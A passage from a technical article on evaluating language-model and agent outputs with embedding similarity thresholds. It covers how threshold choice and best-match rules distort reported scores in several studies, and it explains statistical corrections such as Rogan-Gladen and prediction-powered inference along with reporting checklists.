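Scores can also change substantially without changing the ranking. *CogniFold* (2026) describes a memory system that groups the events an AI agent encounters into concepts. Its benchmark has six scenarios, each with about 42 events generated from a prepared list of concepts. It measures how well seven memory systems recover those concepts. A recovered concept matches a prepared one if the cosine similarity of their embeddings, computed with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, is at least 0.75, and each concept can match only once. The final score is the harmonic mean of the resulting F1 and a language model's quality rating.

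CogniFold's combined score fell from 0.501 at a threshold of 0.65 to 0.476 at 0.75 and 0.418 at 0.85. The combined score fell less than F1 because it includes a quality rating that doesn't depend on the threshold. With CogniFold's average rating of 0.733, these scores imply that F1 fell from about 0.38 to 0.29, a drop of 23%, compared with 17% for the combined score.

*CogniFold* reports that the ranking of the systems stayed the same at all five thresholds tested, but gives figures across those thresholds only for its own system. The reported scores confirm part of this claim. The runner-up, GraphRAG, scored 0.323 at 0.75, and a stricter threshold can only remove matches, so it can't have overtaken CogniFold at 0.80 or 0.85, where CogniFold scored at least 0.418.

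The arithmetic isn't enough to determine how the systems would rank at lower thresholds. GraphRAG's F1 would have had to double, from 0.23 to about 0.47, to catch up at a threshold of 0.65. That seems unlikely, but Direct Rewrite's coverage more than doubled when Yoon and Lee lowered their threshold by the same 0.10.

Some systems return the names of people and things, GraphRAG returns summaries of groups of related items, and CogniFold returns labelled concepts. The prepared answers are also labelled concepts, which could raise CogniFold's cosines whatever the threshold, much as style does for system B.

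### A threshold tuned on human labels

Fitting a threshold to human judgements is better than choosing a round number, but may still leave many errors. Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*, tested how well language models find a paper's hypothesis, on a dataset of 2,257 social and behavioural science papers. They rated a sample of extracted hypotheses against the annotated ones on a four-point scale and counted the top two grades as correct. They tried every threshold from 0.10 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 on cosine similarities from Google's Gemini embeddings. The best threshold, 0.89, gave an F1 of 0.72.

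If precision and the true positive rate were equal at that threshold, 28% of accepted extractions would be wrong and the evaluation would reject 28% of the correct ones. An F1 of 0.72 may also be only slightly better than accepting every extraction, which would give an F1 of 0.67 if half the rated extractions were correct.

The evaluation also applies the threshold to individual sentences, although Koneru and colleagues fitted it to whole extractions. They split each extraction into sentences and compared every sentence with the annotated hypothesis. A sentence may lack context that the whole extraction includes, so its cosine can be lower even if the extraction is right. The error rates at 0.89 may therefore differ from those on the rated sample.

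These errors matter more for some of the study's comparisons than for others. Averaged over four language models, F1 for finding the hypothesis was 0.39 when the models read the full paper and 0.50 when a trained search system first picked out five paragraphs. Each model presumably writes similarly in both conditions, so its error rates should be similar too, which would make the real improvement look smaller.

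Comparing the models with each other is riskier. When given the paragraph with the right answer, Llama 3.2 had an F1 of 0.61 and gpt-oss had 0.81. A model that copies the hypothesis word for word gets a cosine similarity close to 1, while one that paraphrases it faithfully could fall below 0.89. Part of the difference between the models could therefore come from how closely they copy.

The study also uses the same threshold to compute both F1 and one of the factors it offers to explain F1. Koneru and colleagues found that F1 was higher when a larger share of the sentences given to a model had a cosine similarity of at least 0.89 with the annotated hypothesis. They treat this share as a measure of how much relevant text the model received. But if an irrelevant sentence wrongly passes the threshold and the model copies it, both the share and F1 rise. Using human labels to identify the relevant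 sentences would remove this overlap.

### When one match is enough

An evaluation with a strict threshold can still be easy to pass if a single match among many comparisons counts as success. Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield, a tool that uses a language model to list security threats to a computer system, and compared its output with 243 threats that experts wrote in 15 case studies. The tool ran 30 times on each case. In each run, Grofsky compared each expert threat with the three generated threats of the same type (such as spoofing or tampering), which made 21,870 pairs across all runs. A run succeeded if at least one of its pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more.

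Of the pairs, 1,594 (7.3%) reached the 0.7 similarity threshold, but 397 of the 450 runs counted as successes. In case 15, 2.6% of pairs reached the threshold, yet 26 of the 30 runs succeeded. Grofsky tested whether the tool produces threats similar to those of experts by checking whether the success rate was significantly above 50%, which it was in 14 of the 15 cases.

An average run had about 49 pairs. If the pairs were independent, more than half of such runs would succeed with a pass rate of 1.4% per pair. Any two spoofing threats share some vocabulary, so some pairs would probably pass even if the tool had described the wrong system. Comparing the expert threats for one case with the generated threats for another would measure how often this happens.

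Grofsky set the threshold at 0.7, the top of the 0.5 to 0.7 range found in earlier research. The median cosine similarity was 0.515, so a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted more than half of all pairs. A threshold of 0.6 would have accepted about a quarter.

Grofsky also chose an encoder based on how its scores looked, using stsb-roberta-large even though its developers had deprecated it for sometimes producing poor embeddings. One alternative missed several obvious matches, and another gave very high cosines to threats with little in common. Either problem could have come from bad ranking or only from a different score scale. Comparing AUROCs on labelled pairs would have shown which.

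The generated threats had a median length of 13 words, compared with 21 for the expert ones. If an expert's description includes details that the tool leaves out, their cosine similarity may be lower even when both describe the same attack. The test could therefore be too strict for individual pairs and too lenient for whole runs.

### Matching averages instead of texts

Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) also used the best-match rule in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, where language models imitated the technology forum on Voat, a website similar to Reddit. They grouped the simulated discussions into about 24 topics per run and used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to compare these with 140 topics from the real forum. At a threshold of 0.50, 99.6% of the simulated topics had a match, and the best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.687.

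Each simulated topic could match any of 140 real topics, and the simulation drew its links from the real forum, so a high match rate was likely even if the discussions differed in detail. The rate also doesn't measure how many of the real topics the simulation reproduced. The best matches for 24 simulated topics can include at most 24 of the 140 real ones, so a simulation could miss most of the forum's topics and still get 99.6%.

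Comparing topics instead of single texts raises the scores further. Tomašević and colleagues represent each topic by the average embedding of up to 200 discussions. If every discussion's embedding has length one, the cosine of two such averages is

$$\cos(\bar a,\bar b)=\frac{s_{ab}}{\sqrt{s_{aa}\,s_{bb}}}$$

where $s_{ab}$ is the average cosine of a discussion from one topic with a discussion from the other, and $s_{aa}$ and $s_{bb}$ are the averages within each topic, counting each discussion's cosine of 1 with itself. If discussions from different topics have an average cosine of 0.30 and those within a topic have one of 0.45, the topics themselves have a cosine of 0.67. Averaging removes much of what makes each discussion different, so a threshold of 0.50 is more lenient for topics than for single texts.

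A higher threshold wouldn't necessarily have kept the better matches. In one run, the simulated topic "AI ethics" had a cosine similarity of 0.69 with a real topic on artificial intelligence and humanity, while a topic on censorship and free speech on platforms had a similarity of 0.74 with one on copyright and a trade agreement. A threshold of 0.70 would reject the first match and keep the second, which looks weaker.

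### Counting distinct ideas

Researchers can also use a threshold to count how many different ideas a language model produces. A program reads the ideas in turn and discards any that is too similar to one it has already kept. If all $n$ ideas are really different, but each comparison has a probability $p$ of a false match, the number kept is approximately

$$k=\frac{\ln(1+pn)}{p}$$

This follows because a new idea must avoid falsely matching any of the $k$ ideas already kept. The probability that it does so is about $e^{-pk}$ if the comparisons are independent.

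| Ideas generated, all different | Kept if $p$ = 0.1% | Kept if $p$ = 0.5% | Kept if $p$ = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 693 | 358 | 240 |
| 4,000 | 1,609 | 609 | 371 |
| 10,000 | 2,398 | 786 | 462 |

With a false positive rate of 1%, increasing the number of ideas from 4,000 to 10,000 adds only 91 to the count. A researcher could easily conclude that the model had stopped producing new ideas, even though all 10,000 were new. If scores are normally distributed, the thresholds for the 0.1% and 1% columns are only about 0.8 standard deviations apart.

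Style affects this count too. A model that gives every idea the same opening and layout will have higher cosines between its ideas, and so a higher false positive rate, than a model that varies its format. If two models each produce 1,000 different ideas, the one with a false positive rate of 0.1% would appear to have almost twice as many as the one with a rate of 0.5%. Measuring diversity by the average distance between texts avoids the threshold, but a shared format still lowers that average.

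Some tests count an idea as novel only if no earlier text is too similar to it. As with a growing cache, each added text is another chance for a match above the threshold, so two studies could report different novelty rates for the same ideas because one searched more papers.

CogniFold's reported compression depends on its merging threshold. The system merges two concepts if their cosine is at least 0.85, and it reduced the events in each scenario to between 7 and 12 concepts, an average of 4.6 events per concept. Lowering the threshold would raise that average, whether or not the extra merges were right. The compression figure is therefore hard to interpret without checking the merged pairs. The benchmark's separate test against prepared concepts is a partial check.

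A threshold can also shape a model before anyone evaluates it. Yoon and Lee penalise G-STEER during training for asking a question whose cosine similarity to an earlier one is above 0.86. Two questions that differ only in a key word, such as a budget for travel and a budget for equipment, could score above that threshold, and the model would learn to avoid a useful question.

Koneru and colleagues filter training data in a similar way. They train their search system with examples of what to avoid, which are paragraphs that resemble the right one but don't contain the hypothesis. They discard a candidate if any of its sentences scores above 0.89 in similarity to the annotated hypothesis, because that sentence may be a paraphrase. A paraphrase that scores 0.87 therefore stays in the data and trains the system to avoid a correct paragraph, while an unrelated sentence that scores 0.90 removes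 a useful example.

The evaluation also uses 0.89 as its passing score. If both steps use the same embeddings, training therefore never teaches the system to avoid a paragraph that the evaluation would count as a match. This might give the trained system a small advantage over the untrained ones.

### Giving a cosine the name of a concept

Social scientists use distances between embeddings to measure novelty, creativity and bias. Li and colleagues use the term "Proxy Presumption" for treating such a distance as the concept itself without testing that assumption. Two papers could be far apart because one has a new idea, or because they come from different fields with different vocabularies, and researchers can't tell which from the distance alone.

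Li and colleagues support this with a proof that unsupervised training can't single out the concept. They assume that a text depends on independent, normally distributed hidden factors with equal variance, one of which is the concept. Rotating these factors gives exactly the same distribution of texts, so it's impossible to determine from the data which direction is the concept.

The proof matters for anyone who reads a concept from one coordinate of an embedding. It matters less for cosines, because rotation doesn't change them and because most encoders used for similarity learn from matched pairs, which provide some information about what differences to ignore. The formula with $c$ and $z$ is the stronger argument, because it shows that topic and style can dominate a cosine even if an encoder separates them perfectly from the concept.

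The paper recommends defining the concept first, with examples that score high, low and in between, and then running five kinds of test:

| Test | What the researcher checks |
| --- | --- |
| Stability | Whether small changes to the encoder, the prompt or the text preparation leave the scores nearly the same |
| Convergent validity | Whether the scores agree with an independent measure, such as expert ratings |
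| Discriminant and incremental validity | Whether topic, style and length already explain the scores, and whether the scores add anything to them in predicting human labels |
| Known groups | Whether the scores separate texts that experts agree are high or low |
| Prediction | Whether the scores predict later outcomes that the concept should affect |

The stability test is especially useful for thresholds. Li and colleagues recommend an intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, which falls if one version of the measure gives higher scores than another. An ordinary correlation ignores such a shift, which could change most decisions at a fixed threshold.

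They also suggest reducing the influence of topic and style by having a language model rewrite each text to remove the concept and keep the rest, then subtracting the rewritten text's score from the original's. For novelty, the model might delete the paper's claims to be new. But an idea can be new even if the paper never says so, and that novelty would remain in both texts, so the subtraction would cancel it.

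In a worked example, Li and colleagues tested a measure of gratitude in online comments. All eight versions separated comments that people had labelled as grateful from the rest with an AUROC of at least 0.94, and the intraclass correlation was 0.85. Length and punctuation explained 2% of the variation in the scores, while topic explained 78%. Topic and style predicted the human labels with an AUROC of 0.966, and adding the measure raised this to 0.983.

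The 78% probably isn't a serious failure, because the topic variables come from the words in each comment, including "thanks" and "thank you", which express the gratitude itself. Removing the influence of these variables would remove most of what the measure is meant to detect. The discriminant test therefore depends on a decision about which features belong to the concept, and that decision can't be made statistically. The example also uses a classifier's estimated probability of gratitude instead of a plain cosine, so it doesn't directly test the practice that the paper criticises.

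To see how common the problem is, Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers from language-technology conferences that propose measures of social concepts. The clearest finding is that researchers often test whether a measure is repeatable but seldom test what else it might be measuring. Eleven papers gave full evidence that their measure was stable, but only one fully showed agreement with an independent measure, and only one fully showed that its measure predicted an outside outcome. None fully showed that its measure was distinct from features such as topic and style, though 11 had partial evidence. The sample is small, and Li and colleagues recommend that future work use independent raters to check this kind of coding.

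Li and colleagues argue that agreement with human labels does not show that a measure is good enough, because a correlation of 0.7 can come entirely from a confounder. A toxicity classifier, for example, could agree with human raters because both wrongly mark African American English as toxic. Similarly, when an evaluation compares two systems, high overall agreement with human markers can hide different error rates for each system. The human check therefore has to cover each system separately, which also provides the error rates needed to estimate the true success rates.

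## How can an evaluation correct for its threshold's errors?

A researcher who knows a system's true and false positive rates can work back from its reported success rate to the true one. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate $r$ gives

$$r_{\text{reported}}=\text{FPR}+r\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r=\frac{r_{\text{reported}}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978), a paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It corrects system A's reported rate of 31% in the earlier example to (0.31 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05) = 40%, and system B's 37.5% to (0.375 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15) = 30%. Both are the true rates, so A is now ten points ahead of B instead of 6.5 behind. The formula works for any yes-or-no marker, and recent studies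 mostly apply it to language models acting as judges.

### Dividing by a small number

In practice, the error rates are estimates from answers that a person has checked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

$$\frac{1}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}\left[\frac{r_{\text{reported}}(1-r_{\text{reported}})}{n}+\frac{(1-r)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}+\frac{r^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}\right]$$

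where $n$ is the number of answers marked automatically, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of wrong and right answers that a person checked. If a person checks 200 further random answers from system A, about 80 will be right and 120 wrong, and the corrected 40% has a 95% margin of ±8.4 points.

The margin grows quickly as the true and false positive rates approach each other. With a true positive rate of 0.55 and a false positive rate of 0.45, the same 200 labels give a margin of ±76 points, which is useless. Even if both rates were known exactly, the margin would be ±31 points. Thresholds this poor are in use. The shipped and recommended thresholds in Frias's audit had a median balanced accuracy of 0.525, which means the two rates differ by only 0.05. The correction divides by this difference, so a one-point sampling error in the reported rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected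 one.

The corrected rate is sometimes below 0 or above 1. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for epidemiologists, treats such results as a sign that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. Small samples can also produce them by chance.

### Why each system needs its own error rates

Measuring the error rates once and using them for every system requires fewer labels, but it can't fix a wrong ranking. If we correct two systems with the same rates, FPR cancels out, and the difference between their corrected rates is the reported difference divided by TPR − FPR. This widens the gap but keeps the order. The corrected rates are 40% for A and 50% for B using A's error rates, and 21% for A and 30% for B using B's.

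*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a real case from the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. A language model judged whether the reasoning of two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, led to the right answer. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better, but the raw judgements put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with error rates measured on Qwen's answers put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. The judge's true and false positive rates differed by 0.38 for Qwen but 0.09 for Gemma. Correcting each model separately with the Rogan-Gladen method removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

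A statistical test for a difference in the judge's error rates doesn't settle whether two models can safely share a correction. On the mathematics questions, Fiedler couldn't rule out that the judge separated right from wrong answers equally well for both models. The shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind, by 8.9 points, even though the two models were practically tied.

High agreement with human markers does not guarantee an accurate success rate. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) showed that an automatic marker that agrees with the truth on 95% of answers can still give a success rate five percentage points too high or too low. If errors of that size go in opposite directions for two systems, the measured difference between them is off by ten points.

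### Prediction-powered inference

Instead of estimating two error rates, a researcher can estimate the average error directly. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) does this by combining $N$ automatic labels $f$ with $n$ answers that have both an automatic label and a human label $y$:

$$\hat r=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)$$

Suppose the threshold accepts 310 of system A's 1,000 answers. Among 200 further random answers, a person finds 80 right, while the threshold accepts 62. The automatic rate is therefore 9 points too low on the checked answers, and adding 9 points to 31% gives 40%. The 95% interval is

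$$\hat r\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-y}$ is the variance of the errors and $\sigma^2_f$ that of the automatic labels. Using the human labels alone gives $\pm1.96\sqrt{\sigma^2_y/n}$. With plenty of automatic labels, the combined estimate is therefore better if the errors vary less than the human labels do. For system A, the variances are 0.14 and 0.24.

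A tuned version, PPI++, gives the automatic labels a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat r_\lambda=\bar y+\lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{unlabelled}}-\bar f_{\text{labelled}})$$

At $\lambda=0$ this is the human average, and at $\lambda=1$ it is the original estimator. The best weight for system A is about 0.6. The table compares the margins for the two invented systems, each with 1,000 automatic labels and 200 human labels. The margins assume that the samples are independent.

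| Method | A, true rate 40% | B, true rate 30% | A's lead of 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±8.4 | ±7.5 | ±11.2 |
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 | ±6.4 | ±9.3 |
| Prediction-powered | ±6.0 | ±5.8 | ±8.3 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | ±5.3 | ±4.8 | ±7.2 |

Here the Rogan-Gladen correction is worse than ignoring the automatic labels. Lee and colleagues calculated that, for the correction to do better, a marker that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be more than about 85% accurate, even in the most favourable case of unlimited automatic labels and a true rate of 50%. If scores are normally distributed, an encoder with an AUROC of 0.90 reaches only 82% accuracy at its best balanced threshold.

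The automatic label can be a calibrated probability, or even the raw cosine in the tuned version, instead of a yes or no, and then the evaluation has no threshold. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays correct on average for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the predictions are biased. Bad predictions only make it less precise. When Dorner and colleagues replaced a judge's yes-or-no labels with its probabilities, the estimates became consistently more precise.

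### How many human labels it saves

The saving depends on $\rho$, the correlation between automatic and human labels. With a total of $N_{\text{all}}$ answers, $n$ of them checked by a person, the tuned estimate is as precise as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,(1-n/N_{\text{all}})}$$

human labels alone. For system A, $\rho^2$ is 0.47 and 200 labels do the work of about 330. More automatic labels help only up to a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, here 1.9. Dorner and colleagues proved that for yes-or-no labels no unbiased method can beat this limit. They also showed that it is at most 2 if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model succeeds.

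Embedding scores have a mixed record at reducing the need for human labels. In an early application, *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussman and Liang, 2018) used a vector-similarity score to help rate news summaries, and the gain was equivalent to only 6% more human labels. In *SEFORA*, the best embedding method had a correlation of 0.67 and Gemini had one of 0.81. When estimating an average rating, these correlations would be equivalent to having up to 1.8 and 2.9 times as many human labels, respectively.

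Results for language-model judges vary as well. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, using human labels for 10% of about 400 to 500 comparisons per pair. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with the original prediction-powered method and 27 to 30 with the tuned one. But applying the ordinary formula to the 41 to 49 human labels alone gives intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges don't seem to have made the estimates more precise.

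Weak correlation and few labels probably explain this. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that when $\lambda$ is estimated from the data, the tuned estimate is always worse than the human labels alone if there is no correlation, and otherwise becomes better only above a minimum sample size. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), which also used human preferences, tuning gave only a marginal gain. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using.

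The correction can be worthwhile even when it saves few labels. Arawjo had six language models score 860 student essays on four topics, then averaged their scores. The averages agreed fairly well with human scores (weighted kappa of 0.66, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). A standard test on the uncorrected averages found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had overrated the essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. With 30 human labels per topic, the prediction-powered test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Over 300 random choices of those labels, it found a false difference 5% of the time, which is the error rate it was designed to have.

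Rankings of many systems remain uncertain with few labels. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), rankings made with human labels for 5% of the items correlated with the true ranking at 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.79 on another. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the tuned method correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. The interval started at 5.9, so it excluded the true lead. A second judge gave a similar overestimate from the same labelled questions, so an unlucky sample is a likely cause.

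### Which answers to label

Prediction-powered inference needs the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers under evaluation. Suppose the labelled answers for system A come from an easier dataset, where 60% are right. The threshold would accept 44% of them, so the correction would add 16 points instead of 9 and give an estimate of 47% instead of 40%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 40% if the error rates were the same in both datasets, which is its main advantage according to Lee and colleagues. Assuming equal error rates is risky with cosine similarity, because the false positive rate rises when wrong answers resemble the reference more closely.

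Labelling only the answers near the threshold is tempting, since those are the doubtful ones. An invented set of 1,000 answers shows the problem:

| Score | Answers | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Far below the threshold | 500 | 50 |
| Just below | 150 | 60 |
| Just above | 150 | 90 |
| Far above | 200 | 190 |

The true success rate is 39% and the reported rate is 35%. Among the 300 answers near the threshold, the true positive rate is 60% and the false positive rate is 40%, compared with 72% and 11% overall. Putting the near-threshold rates into the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a success rate of −25%. The average error among these 300 answers is zero, so prediction-powered inference leaves the reported 35% unchanged.

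A researcher can still label more answers near the threshold by giving each label a weight of one over its chance of selection, $\pi_i$. Applied to prediction-powered inference, the reweighting in Chen and colleagues' general formula gives

$$\hat r=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1N\sum_{i\in L}\frac{y_i-f_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $N$ now counts all the answers and $L$ is the labelled set. Suppose a person labels one in three answers near the threshold and one in ten of the others. A typical sample near the threshold has 50 right answers and 50 accepted ones, so its errors cancel. The 70 other labels include 24 right answers and 20 accepted ones. Each of those four missing successes stands for ten, which adds 4 points and gives 39%. No weight can make up for answers that had no chance of selection.

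In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) sample labels in proportion to the remaining uncertainty and reweight them, which can narrow the interval. With the formula above, the best sampling rate is proportional to the square root of the error rate. Answers near the threshold would then be labeled at only two to three times the rate of the others, so most of the scale still needs labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of prediction-powered inference assume a fixed sampling plan, so choosing each new label based on earlier ones requires special methods.

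The labels also have to be new, because a threshold looks better than it is on the answers used to choose it. Arawjo applies this rule even to informal adjustments, such as rewording a judge's prompt after looking at disagreements, and recommends at least 30 labels per system. Many comparisons need more, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the number. Estimating system A's rate within ±5 points takes about 370 human labels alone, or about 195 with an unlimited supply of automatic labels.

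### What a threshold sweep can reveal

A threshold sweep recomputes the results at many thresholds from the same stored scores, so it takes almost no extra compute. The range should be based on the distribution of scores, for example from a threshold that accepts 90% of answers to one that accepts 10%, because a step of 0.05 can be tiny relative to one encoder's spread of scores and huge relative to another's. A sweep can expose a result that depends on one setting, such as G-STEER's lead, which appeared at only one of six thresholds. The sweep has to include every system, since the ranking can change even if the results for the researcher's own system barely change.

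A stricter check is to compare the corrected success rates across thresholds. The true success rate doesn't depend on the threshold, so a valid correction should give about the same answer at each one. If a researcher corrects system B with system A's error rates at the five thresholds from the earlier sweep, the results are 56%, 51%, 50%, 53% and 62%. This variation is a sign that A's error rates don't fit B. With B's own error rates, the result is 30% at all five thresholds. Similar results at neighboring thresholds don't prove that a correction is valid, however, because the three middle values differ by only three points and are all about 20 points too high.

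A conclusion can also hold at every threshold even though the score measures the wrong property. Kazmierczak and colleagues found, for example, that CLIP's score for a paw mostly reflects whether the photograph shows the right kind of animal. Suppose two photo collections show the same number of paws, but the second has more dogs with their paws hidden. The second would appear to contain more paws at practically any useful threshold. Human labels for visible paws would reveal the mistake.

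Those labels must also record the property the evaluation is meant to measure. If raters judge whether an answer resembles the reference, even a perfect correction estimates how many answers resemble it, which may differ from how many are correct.

### What others need in order to check the result

Arawjo and Fiedler both provide reporting checklists for language-model judges. Adapted to similarity thresholds, they suggest publishing the following:

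| Item | What a reader can check |
| --- | --- |
| Exact encoder version, text preparation and any centring or whitening | Whether the same texts give the same cosines |
| Score distributions for right and wrong answers, separately for each system | How much they overlap, and whether one system's scores are higher throughout |
| How the researchers chose the threshold, and on what data | Whether the test data influenced the choice |
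| Results for every system across a range of thresholds | Whether the ranking depends on the threshold |
| Both error rates for each system, with counts and intervals | Whether a correction is stable, and whether the systems can share one |
| How the researchers selected answers for labelling, and what they asked the raters | Whether the labels are representative and concern the right property |
| Raw and corrected results, with the method and interval | How much the conclusion depends on the correction |

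Releasing the individual scores and human labels is better still, because readers can then try other thresholds and corrections themselves.

A new encoder needs a new threshold and a fresh test, even if it ranks pairs better than the old one. A provider may update a hosted encoder without notice, so it helps to store a few hundred pairs with their cosines and recompute the cosines before each evaluation. This check won't detect a change in the data, such as longer answers or a new subject, because the stored pairs stay the same. Detecting that requires human labels for a new random sample of current answers.
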